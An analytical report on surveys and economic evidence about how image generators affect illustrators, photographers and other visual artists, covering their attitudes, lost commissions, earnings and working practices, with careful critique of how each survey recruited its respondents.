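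For illustrators, the most important difference between cameras and generators is probably that a camera can only photograph what is in front of it. Painters could leave likenesses to photographers and turn to things that nobody could photograph, as Baudelaire hoped they would. Illustrators made a living for the next century and a half partly by drawing dragons, cutaway engines and talking rabbits. Generators produce those as easily as faces, and it isn't obvious which subjects are left for illustrators to move to.

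### Pictures without training

Allen also argued that generators let more people make art. Few people can compete with the best chess players, he told Westword, but "Anyone can be an artist, which is the way that it should be." This argument is strongest for people who have ideas but could never have drawn them because of a disability or long working hours that left no time to practise. It also applies to the many pictures nobody would have paid an illustrator to make, such as one of a child's imaginary friend. These benefits are real, and most of them do artists no harm.

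Pencils are cheap and drawing was always open to anyone, so generators give people access to pictures more than to the activity that artists value. But learning to draw well takes years that many people can't spare. Whether access to pictures is enough depends on what the person wanted. Reuß asked seven creative professionals aged 20 to 45 whether working with generative AI is as fulfilling as designing without it, and found mixed feelings.

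The access argument is also in tension with the claim that directing a generator is a demanding skill. If the skill takes years to learn, generators have not opened art to everyone. Both claims could be true if generators are like photography, where anyone can take a snapshot but few people can take a great portrait. But that requires a visible gap between beginners and experts, and Allen's win is evidence that the gap was small in 2022. He had taken up generators that year, and he won his category in the first art competition he entered.

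Critics also doubt that companies deserve credit for opening up art. For *Navigating the Automation of the Arts*, Frątczak and colleagues (2026) interviewed British artists, curators and organisers and held focus groups with them. They call "the democratisation of artistic creativity" a guise under which unjust machine-learning techniques erode creators' rights, and contrast today's generators with earlier AI art, which artists led. Unlike people who learn to draw, those who rely on a subscription can lose the means of making pictures when the company changes the product or the price. One artist whom Sanchez and colleagues interviewed thought wide access had also made the pictures more alike, so that "aesthetics actually become constrained rather than expanded".

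Software that lets anyone make a picture also lets clients, such as games companies, make their own. Allen himself paid for illustrations before he became an AI artist.

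## Why surveys of artists disagree

Surveys of visual artists can report very different attitudes toward generative AI. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 verified professionals between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 99 percent disliked generative AI, 85 percent never used it in their work and 80 percent believed they were competing with it. A few months later, Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) placed 41 percent of nearly 2,000 respondents in a "pragmatic middle", open to AI but unconvinced. Of that group, 86 percent said AI had been positive for their work.

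Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If both teams had asked random samples of the same profession the same question, their results would seldom have differed by more than six points with samples of this size. But the teams reached different people and asked them different questions.

### Who the 378 were

Jiang, the lead author, is an illustrator and computing researcher who recruited respondents mostly through other artists. Convention flyers and requests passed on by trusted colleagues brought in 35 people. The other 343 answered a screening form that artists in Jiang's network shared on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. They had to supply evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio, before receiving a personal link to the questionnaire. Respondents received no payment, so most presumably took part because they cared about the subject.

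Any income from visual art was enough to qualify, but three-quarters of respondents made their living mainly from art. Of the 378 respondents, 218 lived in the United States, 80 in Europe and 38 in Canada. About two-thirds identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. Jiang and colleagues suggest that image generators may therefore disproportionately harm marginalised people, who can find art easier to enter than ordinary employment. The figures may equally reflect how the survey was shared among friends, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

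The researchers acknowledge that the main weakness is their sample, and they do not claim that it represents all professional visual artists. Their invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which they think may have attracted people with strong negative views and put off everyone else. They also warn that the fiercest critics may avoid studies of how artists *use* AI. Both effects are plausible, so the wording of an invitation can bias a sample in either direction.

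Even so, the 378 respondents did not always choose the most negative answer. Nearly all disliked generative AI, but only 54 percent said it had reduced their income, and 43 percent reported no effect. About two-thirds had seen no change in how quickly clients or employers expected work, and 17 percent felt positive about the future of their careers. An illustrator and printer said generated art "just brought me more customers". People answering purely out of anger would not have made these distinctions, so the survey is credible about its own respondents, but it is a poor guide to how many other artists would agree with them.

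### Refusal at work

Most of the 378 respondents practised refusal, which means choosing not to use generators and can extend to turning down clients or software. Some had tried the early products and given up. One illustrator said the tools had never produced a usable result, and another stopped using Midjourney after learning that its developers had taken artists' work without permission. Others found generators hard to avoid because software companies were adding them to programs the artists already used. A graphic designer had put off updating Photoshop and kept switching off new features. An illustrator stopped using Adobe's tools for fear that a client's pictures would become training data.

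Artists also refuse generative AI by choosing whom they work for. A comics artist described "a somewhat curated clientele", many of whom came partly because the artist did not use it. Artists who sell directly to the public said that buyers often wanted work made by a person and that most conventions ban AI-generated pictures from the areas where artists have stalls.

Refusing to use AI seems to be much harder for employees. About a third of respondents had bosses or clients who encouraged AI, about a third had bosses or clients who discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Those who were discouraged from using it were mostly freelancers or people who dealt with clients, and the clients were concerned about copyright, quality and reputation. Those who were encouraged tended to have formal jobs. One had heard a boss say that "employees who want a future in this company" had to embrace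 AI, although every department that tried it had reported mixed results. An illustrator and animator avoided discussing AI with managers to prevent arguments.

The even split probably understates the pressure on both sides, because some people chose "neither" when they had received opposite messages. One illustrator, for example, had publishing clients who strongly enforced a ban on AI and advertising clients who were more relaxed. Artists who refuse to use AI also have little collective protection. Only 43 respondents belonged to a labour organisation, and 57 percent said AI had weakened their bargaining power. If freelancers are freer to refuse, a sample with many freelancers will contain more non-users than one drawn from company design departments, even if both groups hold the same opinions.

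### Adobe's four groups

Adobe grouped its respondents by their attitudes to AI and how much they used it. A quarter were "AI Champions", of whom 85 percent felt excited about AI and 47 percent used it daily. Another 24 percent were "Enthusiastic Converts", who were somewhat less excited but also mostly pleased with the results. The pragmatic middle mostly used AI every week. The remaining 10 percent were "Deliberate Skeptics", who hardly used it, and 56 percent of them said it had harmed their work. Nearly half of this last group had at least ten years' experience.

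*How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) reports that 86 percent of the pragmatic middle called AI positive, but Adobe's web summary gives this much-quoted figure for all respondents. Based on the figures for the four groups, the overall share could be 86 percent only if every Champion, and every sceptic who did not call AI negative, called it positive. The web summary also gives the share of all respondents who use AI daily as 38 percent, while the four groups' figures average about 30 percent. It is safer to quote the 86 percent as the figure for the middle group.

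Opinion varied by trade and country. Among American professionals, 54 percent of graphic designers were excited about AI, compared with 42 percent of illustrators and artists. A quarter of the illustrators and artists were sceptical of AI or against it. Illustrators were also the most likely to agree strongly that developers should not train models on artists' work without consent. Half of American professionals were excited about AI, compared with 36 percent in Britain and 30 percent in Japan.

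Surprisingly, only 39 percent of American professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited about AI, compared with 54 percent of those aged 25 to 34. Daily use rose from 18 percent among people with one or two years' experience to 47 percent among those with six to nine, then fell among those with more. Adobe suggests that people welcome AI once they feel secure in their work. Some young respondents gave other reasons, including theft and a wish to improve by their own efforts. One beginner enjoyed learning from mistakes and objected that AI skips the stage "where most of my growth happens", an argument that older artists also make on beginners' behalf.

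Adobe ended the questionnaire for anyone who was "not at all familiar with AI" and discarded their answers. This is sensible for a survey about attitudes, but it raises the measured rate of AI use by excluding people who are unlikely to use it. Parts of the document also read like sales advice, such as the comment about the pragmatic middle, "They are still reachable."

### Four more surveys

The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project surveyed over 2,000 American arts and design graduates in late 2025. According to Creative Bloq, 90 percent were sceptical of generative AI and 52 percent used it professionally. Graduates were more likely to use it if their work already depended on software or if they could "afford the risk". The project is a university nonprofit in Texas and Adobe sells such software, but both link AI use to security.

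The design magazine Creative Boom surveyed its readers in spring 2026 for *The state of the creative industry 2026*. Of 882 respondents, 86 percent used AI tools in their work, but only 10 percent thought AI's overall effect on the industry was positive. The magazine concludes that they are adapting under duress, though it did not publish a count of how many felt forced.

Envato, which sells stock assets and AI tools, surveyed 1,033 people in 103 countries and territories. May (2026) reports in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, a sponsored article in Creative Boom, that 87 percent used AI at work at least occasionally and 58 percent daily. Daily use was up from 49 percent a year earlier, and the share actively avoiding AI rose from 3 to 8 percent. The earlier survey had over 1,700 respondents, according to Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art*, so either change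 may partly reflect a different mix of people.

The Freelance League of Japan ran the largest survey, collecting 24,991 responses online in October 2025 and publishing the results in January 2026. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat” to their livelihood* that 71 percent of respondents drew for a living, most of them as illustrators. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said they did not use AI tools and did not plan to, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*.

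| Who asked | Who answered | Recruitment | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, university researchers | 378 verified visual artists, mostly American | A convention, trusted artists and social media | 99% dislike generative AI; 85% never use it at work |
| Adobe, a maker of generators | Nearly 2,000 creative professionals and paid creators in the US, UK and Japan | An outside research firm; people with no familiarity with AI excluded | 41% in the "pragmatic middle"; 10% sceptics |
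| Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, a nonprofit | Over 2,000 US arts and design graduates | Graduates of more than 100 colleges | 90% sceptical; 52% use AI professionally |
| Creative Boom, a magazine | 882 creative professionals, weighted towards the UK and US | An open call to readers | 86% use AI; 10% think it good for the industry |
| Envato, a seller of stock assets and AI tools | 1,033 creatives in 103 countries and territories | The company's second annual survey | 87% use AI; over half of users have hidden it from a client |
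| Freelance League of Japan, which lobbies government | 24,991 creators, 71% of whom draw for work | An online questionnaire | 88.6% see a serious threat; 62.9% neither use AI nor plan to |

### What "using AI" means

Much of the disagreement about how many artists use AI comes from surveys defining "AI" differently. Jiang and colleagues asked about generative AI for text or pictures, and 88 percent of their respondents never used image generators. Creative Boom and Envato asked about AI tools in general, which could include a chatbot used to edit invoices. In Adobe's survey, 86 percent used AI to research references and styles and 83 percent to brainstorm, both of which an illustrator could do while still drawing every picture by hand.

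Two questions in the same survey can give very different figures for AI use. In Creative Boom's *What are you like?* (2026), an early report on the first 600 or so responses, about 55 percent listed "AI tools" among the tools they used, while 81 people, around 13 percent, said they had never used AI in their creative work. Counting everyone who had tried it even once would therefore put AI use at around 87 percent.

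Questions about attitude differ just as much. Adobe asked whether AI had been good for the respondent's own work, while Creative Boom asked about the industry. A designer who saves two hours a day may well answer yes to the first and no to the second, because other designers also save time and this lowers her fees. The 90 percent "skepticism" among arts graduates includes worries about privacy and the environment, so someone counted as sceptical can still like the pictures. Freelancers can also fear a loss that hasn't happened. In Japan, 88.6 percent saw a serious threat to their livelihood, but about 12 percent said generative AI had reduced their earnings over the past year.

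Differences in wording explain only part of the disagreement. In the Japanese survey, 65 percent strongly agreed that generative AI was a serious threat to their livelihood. In Adobe's survey, 16.5 percent of American illustrators saw a threat to their profession, the lowest share among the four trades covered, and that figure probably also counts only the strongest answer. The remaining gap must come from who answered or from real differences between countries.

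### Who counts as an artist

The surveys differ in whom they count as artists. Jiang and colleagues accepted anyone who had earned money from visual art, and their sample included tattoo artists and sculptors. Adobe combined designers, illustrators, photographers and video makers with "creators" who earn an income from their work. In a separate survey with Harris Poll, Adobe (2026) reached more than 16,000 creators in eight countries. It defined creators as people who regularly make and publish digital content, which could include someone who posts cooking videos. The arts graduates surveyed included architects and people who work in theatre and music.

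A survey can look more favourable to AI if it includes more content creators, because enthusiasm varies by trade. In Adobe's American sample, 58 percent of all creators and 62.5 percent of those earning money from their work were excited about AI, compared with half of the professionals.

The mix of trades doesn't fully explain the gap between Adobe's survey and that of Jiang and colleagues. American illustrators were the least enthusiastic professionals in Adobe's survey, yet only a quarter of them were sceptical or opposed, far from Jiang and colleagues' 99 percent. Surveys of similar groups can disagree too. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* describes a survey by the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association in which 22 percent of about 300 Japanese visual creators had lost income to generative AI. That is almost double the League's figure, though both surveys covered mostly people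 who draw. In a sample of 300, chance might account for five points of the difference, and the surveys ran in different months.

### Sponsors and their questions

Sponsorship is a weak explanation for the high rates of AI use in these surveys. Envato sells AI tools, but Creative Boom, which had no such product to sell, found almost the same rate of use. A third company survey, Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), was also favourable. Nearly nine in ten of the more than 400 creative professionals surveyed said generative AI had made their work better.

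A survey's sponsor probably influences which questions people are asked and which answers make the headline. Adobe asked about satisfaction, efficiency and career optimism. The Freelance League asked about the law on training data, then used the answers to ask the government for transparency rules, compulsory labels and a system for sharing revenue. But when the League asked about ways of sharing revenue, the most common answer, from a third of respondents, was "I can't agree with any option." Far fewer rejected every option in Lovato and colleagues' 2023 survey, though the choices were different.

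Survey answers deserve more trust when they recur across sponsors with opposing interests. In the pragmatic middle of Adobe's survey, 92 percent thought developers should not train models on artists' work without consent. In the League's survey, 61.6 percent wanted developers to need prior permission, and another 26.6 percent wanted training prohibited in principle. Adobe's result suits it better than it would suit some rivals, because Adobe promotes Firefly as a generator trained on licensed pictures. Still, this is about the closest agreement between the vendor's survey and the campaigner's.

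### Admitting to it

Artists may also conceal their use of AI. May reports that more than half of the AI users in Envato's survey, or at least 43 percent of all respondents, had used AI on key client work without telling the client. They did disclose it to Envato, though, and hiding AI use from a client who might object to the price is different from hiding it in an anonymous questionnaire. The result therefore doesn't prove that surveys miss much use.

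Jiang and colleagues' respondents had stronger reasons not to admit using AI. A scientific illustrator and concept artist told the researchers that getting caught with AI art is "a death sentence" for a serious illustrator because art directors blacklist people immediately. Respondents had also shown the researchers their portfolios, and the first author belongs to the same professional community. Some artists who used generators may have denied it or not filled in the survey.

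Artists denying that they use generative AI would have to be very common to explain the gap on its own. Jiang and colleagues found that 15 percent of their 378 respondents used it at work, while the arts-graduate survey found 52 percent. For the true figure among the 378 to be 52 percent, more than four in ten of those who said they never used it would have to be lying. A few probably were, but the people who didn't respond to the survey could account for much more of the gap.

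### The people who do not answer

In a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58 percent of respondents said they had lost commissions to AI (cizucu, 2026). If, hypothetically, the association had sent the questionnaire to 3,000 members and 600 had replied, the 58 percent would be a share of those 600, not of all 3,000.

The 58 percent amounts to 348 people. If none of the 2,400 members who did not reply has lost work, the true share is 348 out of 3,000, or 11.6 percent. If all of them have lost work, it is 2,748 out of 3,000, or 91.6 percent. Based on the answers alone, the true share could be anywhere in between. The range is 80 points wide because 80 percent of members did not reply.

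The usual margin of error, about four points either way for 600 people, doesn't help because it measures only chance variation in random samples and assumes that the members who replied are like those who didn't. More replies narrow the range only if the response rate rises. An association with 30,000 members and 6,000 replies would have the same range, but if half of the original 3,000 replied, the range would shrink to between 29 and 79 percent.

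Following up a sample of the people who didn't respond is usually cheaper. The association could pick 150 of the 2,400 at random and keep calling until it reached them all. If 45 of them, or 30 percent, had lost work, the best estimate for the whole membership would be about 36 percent, give or take about six points. The original headline figure would have been badly wrong even though every respondent told the truth.

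Without a follow-up, the association has to assume how likely members who have lost work are to reply compared with other members, and it can state that assumption openly. If they are equally likely to reply, the true share is 58 percent. If they are twice as likely, it is 41 percent, and if they are three times as likely, it is 32 percent. Assuming they are between one and three times as likely therefore gives a range of 32 to 58 percent. The association could also compare respondents with its membership records on age or specialism, but two wedding photographers of the same age may still differ in whether they have lost work, and so in how likely they are to reply.

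Surveys that use open invitations can't provide even a wide range for what artists in general think. Nobody knows how many people saw Jiang and colleagues' form on Discord or Creative Boom's call to readers, so neither survey has a response rate. The Japanese survey's 25,000 responses make it precise about the people who responded, but they don't show what other illustrators in Japan would have said.

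A survey that isn't mainly about AI avoids part of the problem, because people's feelings about AI have less influence on whether they respond. In summer 2026, the Japanese Trade Union Confederation surveyed 1,000 freelancers of all trades about their working lives. According to AdverTimes' *業務領域への生成AIの影響「すでにある」各業界のフリーランスでクリエイティブ職がトップに* (2026), creative workers were the most likely to say that generative AI was already affecting their work. Artists' complaints are therefore not just a product of surveys about AI.

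The polling company Gallup regularly surveys a panel of US workers from every occupation. Semafor reports that the panel's artists used AI somewhat more than the national average, often to try out ideas, produce drafts or organise their work. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, which uses the same panel for 2023 to 2025, also finds that artists mostly use AI for ideas and support tasks. These results are closer to Adobe's than to Jiang and colleagues'. But Gallup counts composers and art directors as artists and chatbots as AI, so the results don't show how many illustrators refuse to generate pictures.

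## How much paid work artists have lost

If artists' sense of loss came mainly from lost income, it would be strongest among those whose earnings had fallen. About half of the illustrators and photographers who answered the latest trade-body surveys say AI has cost them work. Economists and journalists have studied records kept for other purposes, such as payrolls, job advertisements and uploads to art websites, and found either smaller changes or large ones with several possible causes.

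### Illustrators' commissions

Of the 549 illustrators who answered the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, 46 percent had lost a job because a client chose to use AI, according to Corrêa de Brito's *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (2026). The association's figure for 2025 was 32 percent. The Society of Authors, which also represents illustrators, found 26 percent in January 2024, according to SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026).

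The figures rise each year, but they come from different groups. Only 787 of the Society of Authors' 12,500 members replied to its survey. According to SmarterArticles, the Association of Illustrators surveyed its own members in 2025 but used an open form in 2026. The association asked people to share the form with agents, educators, graduates and creative networks. It began the invitation with a list of harms and said the answers would support campaigning, but it also asked illustrators unaffected by AI to reply.

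A change in the proportion of marginalised respondents cannot explain the whole rise since 2025. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. The overall figure was 46 percent, so the marginalised group must have made up about four in ten respondents. Without them, the figure would have been 36 percent, still above the 2025 figure. Other differences in the sample, such as a larger share of recent graduates or of people angry about AI, could account for some of the rise. The question also seems to have covered any work ever lost, so the share should grow each year even if clients replaced illustrators at a steady rate.

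AI also changed the commissions that went ahead. Beijing News, summarising The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*, reports that 62 percent of the illustrators surveyed had received AI pictures in a client's brief or moodboard. Clients had pressed 31 percent to accept lower fees and 27 percent to deliver sooner. They had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw a generated picture. Corrêa de Brito says these illustrators were hired to do this work, which is a stronger claim, since an illustrator can turn down a request. Comic artists reported losing some jobs to AI and gaining others redrawing or refining its output.

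Among illustrators who could estimate how much they had lost to AI in the past twelve months, more than half had lost at least £2,500, four in ten at least £5,000, and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. The median loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000. This is well below the average of £9,262 that SmarterArticles gives for 2025, probably because a few very large losses raised the average.

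More than half of respondents also said their income from illustration had fallen over the year, and 22 percent said it had fallen by more than half. The association's report warns against blaming all of this on AI, since illustrators have also faced a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets. More people had lost income than had knowingly lost work to AI, which suggests that other causes hurt at least a few of them. But illustrators seldom learn why a client stops hiring them, so some may have lost work to a generator without knowing it.

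### Photographers' losses

Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reports that 58 percent of respondents had lost commissioned work to AI in both the 2025 and 2026 surveys by the Association of Photographers. The figure had been 30 percent in September 2024, according to 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*. The true share is unlikely to have almost doubled in five months and then stopped growing for a year, so at least part of the jump probably comes from a change in who answered.

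The share of photographers who said they had lost work stayed at 58 percent, but the average reported loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900. The new average is probably much less reliable than it looks. PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million", but its conversion to $1.4 million shows that it meant £1.012 million. Dividing that total by £34,900 gives 29, so the average seems to be based on about 29 of the roughly 350 photographers who said they had lost work. With so few people, one photographer who lost £100,000 would add more than £3,000 to the average, and a handful of unusually large losses could have produced most of the increase.

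Based on the 2025 survey, 1854 Photography gives a larger total loss of about £43.2 million, which is £14,400 for each of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members. This applies an average loss to every member, although 42 percent of respondents reported no loss. The members also include students, agents and affiliated businesses, who may never have sold a photograph. Applying the loss to only 58 percent of members would give about £25 million, but that still assumes that members who didn't reply lost as much on average as those who did.

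Reported losses rose by 142 percent, but the association mistakenly wrote in its press release that income "is down by 142%", which is impossible. PetaPixel says respondents' income rose by 10 percent over the year. Losses and income can both rise because a photographer can lose one job and find another, and a reported loss is measured against what she expected to earn. Photographers who gave up altogether may also have left the association and so dropped out of the average.

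Another possible reason is that cheap, high-volume work disappeared first while better-paid commissions remained. The average number of commissioned images licensed per respondent fell from 10,500 to 4,800. The association reports a 65 percent fall, but these averages imply 54 percent. Income could still rise if the lost licences had brought in little money. A few photographers with very large catalogues could also have distorted the averages.

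Photographers became more hostile to AI companies in the year their average income rose. The share with no interest in licensing their pictures for AI training reached 89.9 percent, up 5.8 percent according to Videomaker. Income alone therefore doesn't explain their anger, which fits the complaint that developers took their pictures without asking.

*Brave New World?*, a joint report by five creators' organisations, adds little independent evidence on lost work. According to Newswav, it says that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI, and that 58 percent of photographers had been affected. The Association of Photographers confirms that its 2025 survey is in the report, and the illustrators' figure matches their association's survey of the same year, so citing the report alongside those surveys counts the same answers twice.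 The report also says that one in three creative jobs is at risk, which doesn't measure how many have been lost.

### Uploads to Pixiv

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on artists' opinions. It tracks posts on Pixiv, a site where people share pictures in the style of Japanese comics and animation, after the launch of a prominent image generator. It follows creators who were already on the site and did not adopt AI as their main tool.

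Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists, because artists might have posted less after the launch for reasons other than AI, such as returning to offices after the pandemic. A comic needs the same characters in the same style from panel to panel, which generators were bad at, so AI threatened comic artists less. In an invented example, illustrators go from ten posts a month to seven while comic artists go from ten to nine. The drop of one post among comic artists is attributed to causes that affected both groups, and the further drop of two among illustrators is the estimated effect of AI. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. If AI also discouraged some comic artists, the estimate is too low.

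Kim and colleagues found that illustrators' posts fell significantly relative to comic artists'. They also compared illustrators who drew different characters and series, such as Pokémon. Those whose subjects attracted far more AI pictures cut their uploads more. This comparison is more convincing because a change affecting all illustrators equally could not explain the gap.

Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks after the launch, so viewers were paying them less attention. Illustrators more exposed to AI avoided the tags most common on AI pictures and spread their work over more series, apparently to reduce their risk. They may still be drawing as much as before, but they are choosing subjects to avoid competing with AI.

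Uploads can also fall because artists are withholding their work from AI. The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced its own generator on 11 November 2022 and put members' pictures into the training data by default. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared digital artists who did not use AI with makers of physical crafts, and found that the digital artists published 21 percent fewer works afterwards. Lin interprets this as artists hiding their work from AI. British photographers seem to have done the same. They now show about 9,000 pictures each on their websites, down from 14,000, and their association suspects that they fear scraping.

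Some Pixiv artists may also have been hiding their pictures from AI training. But the loss of bookmarks and the move to other series suggest competition from AI images, because drawing different characters does little to keep an artist's work out of training data. Neither study shows how much money anyone lost. Many people post on these sites for pleasure, and a professional who posts less may be as busy as ever with private commissions.

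### Pay and hours

National data on earnings show much less damage. The economist Christos Makridis compared American artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, could perform or help with. Makridis reports scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, about 0.50 for art directors, about 0.27 for craft artists and 0.04 for dancers. If AI were cutting artists' pay, earnings in the high-scoring occupations should have fallen behind those in the low-scoring ones after late 2022.

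Using payroll data from 2017 to 2024, Makridis estimated that generative AI had a slightly positive effect on earnings, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2023, employment growth was weaker in some of the occupations more exposed to AI, though this result varied with the method. Makridis also used the American Community Survey, a large government household survey that includes freelancers, and found that earnings in the more exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023 but lost part of that gain in 2024.

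The study is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay up to 2024, but weaker evidence about illustrators. Its scores measure exposure to language models, not image generators, which is why composers score higher than animators. If image generators had cut pay by the same amount in every visual occupation, comparing those occupations would not reveal the cut. Anyone who left illustration for another job would probably be counted under the new one.

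Artists' working hours rose more clearly than their earnings from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024. If a designer earned $40,000 for 1,600 hours of work and now earns the same for 1,800, her hourly pay has dropped from $25 to about $22. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be doing more unpaid revision and coordination. Some Chinese digital painters similarly describe producing more pictures for the same money. Makridis also says that pay may lag behind changes in how people work, and that the results don't rule out a risk of displacement.

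W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying, "AI doesn't always displace an occupation. It can simply change the tasks." For example, the article says AI can write an artist's social media posts but can't dance across a stage. This is reassuring for dancers, but an illustrator's main product is a picture, which AI can generate.

### The 200,000 lost jobs

In September 2026 the data journalist Joseph Politano used Bureau of Labor Statistics figures to count more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative and media industries over four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. He found that only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought losses of similar intensity and length (Wilkins, 2026, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*). The steepest falls were in fields such as graphic design, broadcasting, publishing, film and sound recording,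 while museums and the performing arts added jobs.

Politano's count measures how many jobs have been lost, but it doesn't establish that AI is responsible, as the headline claims. The four years it covers began just as ChatGPT appeared, but also near the peak of a television boom. Axios (2026) reports that the wider information sector, which includes telecoms and data processing, has lost 370,000 jobs since its 2022 peak. About a third of those were in film and sound recording, where streaming companies have cut back, firms have merged and production has moved abroad.

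A third of 370,000 is about 123,000. If Politano counted film and sound jobs in the same way, they would make up around 60 percent of his total, leaving perhaps 80,000 for everyone else, including journalists, broadcasters and designers. Illustrators and designers can account for only some of those 80,000 jobs. AI can account for only some of their losses, and nobody has worked out how many.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) counts about 114,000 creative jobs lost in California since late 2022, under a heading that describes the creative economy as shrinking "But Not Because of AI". Film, television and sound jobs fell by 29.6 percent and traditional media jobs by 33.8 percent. AI generators could not do the work of a camera crew in 2023, so other causes probably explain most of those losses. That argument doesn't apply to graphic design, where clients could already use generators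 for some of the work.

### Adobe's job advertisements

In *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026), Adobe, which sells image generators, counted about 10,500 American job advertisements for creative professionals in September 2025 and 11,300 in April 2026, a rise of 8 percent. The share in which employers asked for AI skills rose from 10 to 15 percent. Adobe takes this as a sign that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing the people who do it.

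The rise of 800 advertisements is too small to trust, because Adobe changed its source between the two counts and the switch could easily explain the difference. The September advertisements came from the job site Indeed and the portfolio sites Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, so the April ones came from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The figures also compare autumn with spring, and Adobe notes that an advertisement is not a hire.

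Adobe's interviews are more useful here than its count. Several respondents said they were making fewer social media graphics because clients now generated their own and accepted results that were adequate but not excellent. They reported steady demand for advertisements and other important work. One would expect this if generators took the small jobs first, and the loss might not show up in the number of advertised jobs.

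### Work that leaves no record

Payroll data cover only employees, so they don't show work lost by freelancers. If a magazine replaces ten freelance illustrations with generated ones, its payroll stays the same. If it hires a designer to generate them, employment in the creative industries and the number of job advertisements each rise by one, even though freelancers have lost ten commissions. Adobe found that medium-sized and large companies had increased their share of creative hiring from 64 to 69 percent and were more than twice as likely as small businesses to ask for AI skills. Staff jobs may therefore grow while freelancers lose work.

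Job postings on freelance platforms come closer to measuring those losses. The Decoder describes an early study that found fewer postings for some writing, coding and design jobs after the arrival of ChatGPT and image generators. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) points out that the decline had already begun, with growth in image-related jobs peaking in January 2021, before the public had image generators. Postings fell faster once the tools arrived, so AI probably made the decline worse.

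Lower fees are even harder to attribute to AI. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, one illustrator remembers cover commissions at around £450 fifteen years ago and is now offered some at £350, a cut of more than a fifth before inflation. The watercolour illustrator Willa Gebbie blames smaller budgets, agencies that have lost contracts, and publications that have closed. These can all happen without AI, but clients with tight budgets have a stronger bargaining position if they can threaten to use an image generator. AI may also bring in competitors. Adobe estimates that about twelve million Americans are training for creative work, three times the number who now do it or study it, and that most of them consider AI essential to entering the field.

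Averages can hide a split between full-time and part-time illustrators. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reported that, in a survey called *State of Illustration*, median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but shrinking for part-timers, and more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field. An illustrator who lives on small commissions and a teaching job can lose most of the commissions without much effect on the occupation's average earnings.

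An artist can also keep a job while the work changes. SmarterArticles retells the story of Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian illustrator whose publisher had her type prompts and tidy up the results. Her title and contract stayed the same, but she said she had "ended up becoming a prompt editor". She posted about it on Instagram, gained thousands of followers and resigned. A client in Seattle commissioned her to draw a children's book. Employment records would list her as an employed illustrator who later chose to leave.

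Lost income explains some of artists' distress, but many distressed artists haven't lost any. In the Society of Authors' 2024 survey, 78 percent of illustrators expected AI to reduce their future income, three times as many as had already lost work to it. Almost all of Jiang and colleagues' respondents disliked generative AI, but only 54 percent said it had reduced their income. Fear of losing income later is still a worry about money, so the clearest examples of distress that isn't about money are people with little to fear financially, such as the financially secure documentary photographers who objected to generated pictures.

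## What happens to skill and meaning when artists use generators

Most of the professionals whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed refuse to use generators, so their sense of loss comes mainly from watching other people use them. That feeling may fade with familiarity, as dislike of new software often does, or it may accurately predict what working with generators would be like. Following artists who take up generators and keep using them could show which, but nearly every study has questioned its artists only once.

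### Seventeen painters over five years

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* is a rare exception. In 2021, a year before image generators reached the general public, the researchers recruited 17 Chinese digital painters through social media. Eleven were professionals in fields such as games and publishing, and six were hobbyists. Every year until 2025, the painters scored twelve statements from 0 to 10 and then gave a 45- to 60-minute interview. They received 40 yuan a year, which was probably too little to be the reason anyone stayed in the study.

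| Year | Painters | Positive overall about using generative AI in creative work | Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 2.18 | 7.82 |
| 2022 | 15 | 1.20 | 8.40 |
| 2023 | 15 | 5.07 | 9.07 |
| 2024 | 14 | 8.07 | 9.57 |
| 2025 | 14 | 7.57 | 9.57 |

The paper's main text gives 14 painters for 2023 and 13 for the last two years. The numbers in the table come from its appendix, and the published averages are possible only with those numbers. For example, thirteen people answering in whole numbers can average 8.00 or 8.08, but not 8.07.

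In 2021 only one of the painters had used generative AI in their work, though others had played with it. Within a year generated pictures were widespread on the sites where painters post. The painters' approval dropped to 1.20 even as they learned more about the software, and they called the pictures garbage and soulless. Insults such as "ugly" and "trash" appear 155 times in the 2022 interviews, 34 times in 2023 and hardly ever in 2024.

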